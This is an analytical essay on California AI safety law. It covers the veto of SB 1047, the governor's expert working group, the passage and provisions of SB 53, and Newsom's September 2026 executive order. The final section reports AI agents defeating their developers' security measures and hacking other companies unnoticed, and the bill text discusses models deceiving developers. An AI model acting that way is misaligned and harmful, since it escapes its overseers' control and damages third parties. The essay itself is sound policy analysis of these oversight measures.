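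Gandhi told The Guardian that there was "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street". But AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues, which helps explain why Newsom vetoed the bill despite its support in polls. A governor risks little by defying a majority that will vote on other issues, while investors with a stake in AI are likely to remember a decision that went against them.

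### A narrow bill, a broad alliance or a ballot measure

After the veto, supporters argued about what to try next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much larger bill. That bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on jobs, disinformation and other concerns of unions and actors.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, first attacked SB 1047 as too aggressive but later decided it was worth passing. In his interview for Trazzi's documentary, he said that Newsom had vetoed the bill even though it had become almost toothless. He took the veto as a signal that a bill focused only on catastrophic risk would not find enough political support.

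In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball warned the safety movement against an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders". Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Ball noted that some of them backed the bill even though they dismissed catastrophic risk. He thought they simply disliked AI. Most people in AI safety, by contrast, were enthusiastic about technology, and he didn't want them to lose that. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills, on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, and expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible.

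Alexander doubted that this offer was worth much, because supporters had already weakened the bill a great deal and the big companies had ignored the concessions. He asked whether there was "some hidden group of opponents" who would accept a slightly weaker version, and thought it was up to Ball to show this. He had also noticed that socialist magazines such as Jacobin covered the bill fairly, and suggested that supporters compare what each side would offer and take the better deal.

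Alexander was right about the summer's concessions, but supporters did not need to win over Andreessen Horowitz. They already had the legislature's support, so they needed a bill Newsom would sign. There is little reason to think a broader alliance would have changed his mind. Several unions had backed SB 1047, and the Teamsters had twice failed to get him to sign their own truck bill. A smaller bill might have avoided some of his objections.

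A ballot measure would have avoided Newsom, because the governor cannot veto a law that Californians pass by popular vote. Mowshowitz begged supporters not to try one, writing that nothing was bad enough to justify it. A reader replied that the danger from AI could justify one, and that a measure would probably win easily. The polls make an easy win doubtful, because support fell below half once people heard who was on each side. The opponents' advertisements might also have resembled Rosenblatt's question, unfair as it was.

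Kohler and Klaus, who write for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thought much of SB 1047 was worth keeping. They wanted a mandatory minimum of transparency and care that would still leave companies room to experiment, and they thought outside audits could help develop flexible standards. Since negligence law already applies to AI developers, they thought the next debate should be less about whether to impose liability and more about what careful developers do. They also asked opponents to be more candid about how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters to be more candid about how much they are willing to restrict AI to prevent them.

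### Political support as a muscle

Calvin had considered the possibility of defeat before the veto, in an August interview with 80,000 Hours. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the campaign was using up limited political will on a bill that might look badly designed within a year. Calvin said he was uncertain, but he tended to think political support was "more like a muscle that you build". The union SEIU and other unexpected supporters had backed the bill, and they would remain allies for the next attempt. Taking the bill through the legislature had also improved its wording and shown there was an appetite for it.

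Calvin's example was another of Wiener's bills. To prosecute a car break-in in San Francisco, the authorities used to have to show that the door had been locked, which is hard to prove after a thief has smashed the window. Removing that requirement seemed like common sense to Calvin, yet Wiener had to introduce the bill "three times at least" before it passed in 2024. Calvin concluded that legislators have to see an idea repeatedly before they pass it, so nobody can wait for the right moment and then produce a law "out of the ether".

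He also admitted that the opponents of SB 1047 had "strengthened their own muscles" and built coalitions that would last. This is a serious problem for his argument, because another attempt only helps if supporters gained more from the last one than their opponents did. By October 2024 the supporters had a tested text, the backing of several unions, and majorities in both houses. Their opponents had Pelosi's backing, a network of lobbyists and donors, and proof that they could lose in the legislature and still stop a bill.

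## The governor's working group and the bill of 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for the evidence he said the bill lacked. His instructions, quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called for "workable guardrails" and a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models and their risks.

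Three people led the group. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of an AI institute at Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Jennifer Tour Chayes is dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Kohler and Klaus had argued for keeping much of the bill. Senator Wiener recalled in a podcast interview with Frazier and Rozenshtein (*Scaling Laws*, 2025) that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. The group's report was not hostile, though supporters of the bill could have expected it to be.

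### What the group recommended

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. Calvin, by then vice president of state affairs and general counsel at Encode, called it "a great starting point" in an Encode press release (2025). He praised its emphasis on transparency and public oversight, and said "Californians deserve to know" how the largest companies were handling serious risks. The release's headline went further than Calvin by presenting the draft's recommendations on third-party audits and whistleblowers as key provisions of SB 1047.

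The final report followed on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". It also found that the evidence of danger from weapons and from loss of control over AI had grown in the three months since the draft.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the working group's main findings. On transparency, the group compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Developers know the most about what their models can do, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to see the developers' risk assessments. It was more cautious about specific vulnerabilities, which it thought developers should first disclose to people who could fix them.

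The group noted that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. An employee who warns that a company is about to release a model without following its own safety policy may therefore be unprotected, because the release may break no law. The group suggested considering protection for good-faith warnings about danger, which SB 1047 would have provided. It also suggested that the law require developers to report accidents and near misses and let users report them voluntarily.

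The group's advice on thresholds supported Newsom's view that a model's size is an imperfect guide to danger. It said that no single measure could identify every model that needs regulation, and that lawmakers should be able to replace a measure as well as update its cutoff. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk but also lets regulators consider test results or the number of users. But the group was discussing how to choose which models to regulate, and its advice doesn't amount to a case for regulating only their uses.

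Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but that the draft report did not seriously discuss legal liability. That is a large omission, because SB 1047 was based on a duty of reasonable care. Encode's headline was fair about audits and whistleblowers, but the draft had not revived liability, the part of the bill that had frightened companies most.

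### From a short bill to a signed law

Wiener began SB 53 early in 2025, before the final report came out, with SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its public computing cluster, CalCompute. He told Frazier and colleagues that these were the two least controversial parts of the earlier bill. He said he would consider adding more after the report was released. The Senate passed this short version 37–0. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again co-sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced Calvin's former employer.

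On 9 July, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill to require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and risk assessments and to report serious incidents to the state. In a release from Encode AI (2025), Calvin said he was "thrilled to co-sponsor legislation that builds off the Working Group's insights" and that "Californians do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety". He also said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law, as he had said of SB 1047 a year earlier.

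Congress had been considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which could have made the bill pointless. Encode campaigned against the ban, which the US Senate removed from a budget bill that summer by a vote of 99–1.

A week after the expansion, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further changes. It added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million. It also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, although the bill would not have required that ability.

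By 5 September, lawmakers had removed or scaled back most of these additions. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The July text had required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, but now they would send the state confidential summaries instead. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns.

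Those opponents were still complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Calvin told Transformer. He had said something similar about SB 1047's opponents in August 2024, but it was less true of SB 53's. The California Chamber of Commerce had declared SB 1047 beyond repair, but it opposed SB 53 "unless amended" and thanked lawmakers for the improvements. Anthropic, which had stopped short of formally supporting SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

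OpenAI remained opposed. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments this time, Encode told Johnson in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener, who had complained in 2024 about hearing the governor's objections too late, thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither Encode nor Wiener identified the amendments, so it is unclear whether Newsom's office wanted the audits removed.

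Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes thanks from Wiener and a joint statement by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group was "incredibly proud" to have worked with Wiener and the governor. Teri Olle's organisation, Economic Security California Action, had blamed the tech industry for the veto. It announced the end of a multi-year campaign in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

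### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of general models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plans | Write, follow and publish; take reasonable care | Write, follow and publish; no minimum standard |
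| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | State can sue over harm from a breach of the safety duties | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
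| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees who work on safety risks; no contractors |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the penalty could have been up to $20 million for a first serious violation and $60 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. However, SB 1047 reserved those larger penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its safety practices or ignores its own plan, even if nobody is hurt.

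The last of these offences gives the law most of its force. But SB 53 is fairly close to the "self-certify" arrangement that Calvin criticised in 2024, because each large developer writes its own plan and no outsider has to check whether the company follows it. The law still improves on a voluntary promise, since breaking the plan is now illegal.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in October 2025 that under SB 53 a company with no safety policy could simply admit it, though he expected embarrassment to deter companies from doing so. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is stricter than he suggested. It requires a large developer to write and follow a safety plan covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity and how the company decides that a model is too risky. But it doesn't define how much risk is too much, so a company could comply by writing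 a lax plan and following it.

Transformer concluded that without audits the bill was more "trust" than "verify", because the state would probably learn of a broken promise only if someone inside the company spoke up. This criticism is stronger because the outside testers whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses lost protection under SB 53 in September, though they are well placed to notice a broken promise. Employees in other departments have only the older law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

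SB 53 may still affect liability indirectly. Transformer pointed out that courts could use the published plans to decide what counts as reasonable care. If most developers test for a danger and one does not, an injured person's lawyer could now prove the difference from public documents. SB 1047 would have directed courts to make this comparison, but SB 53 leaves it to ordinary negligence law, which the act expressly preserves.

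### The cheap, dangerous model

SB 53 also leaves out the small, specialised models that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies only to models with broad training data and general uses. A model trained only to design viruses would therefore fall outside the law, whatever it cost. The legislature conceded part of the problem in the act, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

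One improvement on SB 1047 is that SB 53 has no $100 million cost test, so a large company can't escape the law by training a model more cheaply. SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer uses to refine a model after the original training run. This partly answers Dean Ball's point about OpenAI's o1 models, but the computing power a model uses while answering questions still doesn't count.

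The revenue threshold creates a new gap. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. It does not have to write a safety plan, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The working group had warned against tests based on a company's size, because small firms can build powerful and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted this warning when they opposed SB 53. Their objection was reasonable, although covering such firms, as they proposed, would have made the bill broader than the one Newsom signed.

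The state also cannot easily correct the thresholds. SB 1047 would have had an agency update the compute threshold every year, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which the legislature has to pass. Newsom had said in 2024 that regulation must keep pace with the technology, but the bill he signed is less adaptable than the one he vetoed.

### Whether the report made the difference

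SB 53's supporters presented it as the advice of the governor's own experts turned into law, which made it awkward for him to veto. Transformer said this helped the bill's chances, but also noted that SB 53 left out SB 1047's most controversial provision. Because the bill's presentation and contents both changed between 2024 and 2025, the governor's signature alone can't show which change mattered more.

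The audits are a better test of the report's influence. The working group recommended outside checks and the July bill included them, but companies disliked them and lawmakers took them out. The revenue threshold, which spared most companies and which the group had advised against, stayed in the bill and was raised. The report probably made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, but it doesn't explain which parts survived.

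The provisions that survived in SB 53 mostly required what the leading companies already did. In its letter of support, Anthropic said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many rivals followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A company loses little by accepting such a law, and it gains some assurance that its competitors can't save money by dropping precautions.

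Some opponents of SB 1047 accepted a weaker version, SB 53, though Scott Alexander had doubted after the veto that any would. Li welcomed SB 53, and Ball told Transformer in September 2025 that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign it. Ball didn't think mandatory disclosures would do much to reassure the average American about AI, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". The supporters gave up a lot for this acceptance, dropping both liability and audits.

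### Newsom's order of September 2026

By May 2026, Newsom's office was reporting on its website that other states had modelled laws on SB 53, which took effect that year (Governor of California, 2026). The public has had little chance to judge how well SB 53 works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first annual summary of them is not due until 2027.

Newsom himself soon wanted more. In September 2026, he signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) announced his next step a week later, on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state agencies to recommend changes to AI safety law by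 16 November. They had to consider at least four:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety plans and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test regularly
- widening the definition of the incidents that companies must report

The order gave recent events as the reason. People had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes unnoticed for months. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) reported that the agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had added to the public alarm. She called the order a "change of tune" because it revived parts of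 the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The item on incident reports stems from a September 2025 decision. The July version of SB 53 made loss of control over a model reportable if it damaged property. The final version requires a death or an injury, unless the harm is catastrophic or the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent may therefore break into another company's computers and cause real damage without triggering a duty to report it. The July wording would probably have covered some of the attacks that alarmed Newsom a year later.

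The proposal for verifiers also goes further than SB 1047, which would have required only a yearly audit. Five days after the order, Newsom announced four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

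An executive order can't add these duties to state law, so the legislature would have to pass them. Kuang reported that Newsom had suggested a special session. Newsom's list includes outside checks and a shutdown capability, both of which he vetoed in 2024, but it does not mention a duty of reasonable care or liability for harm.
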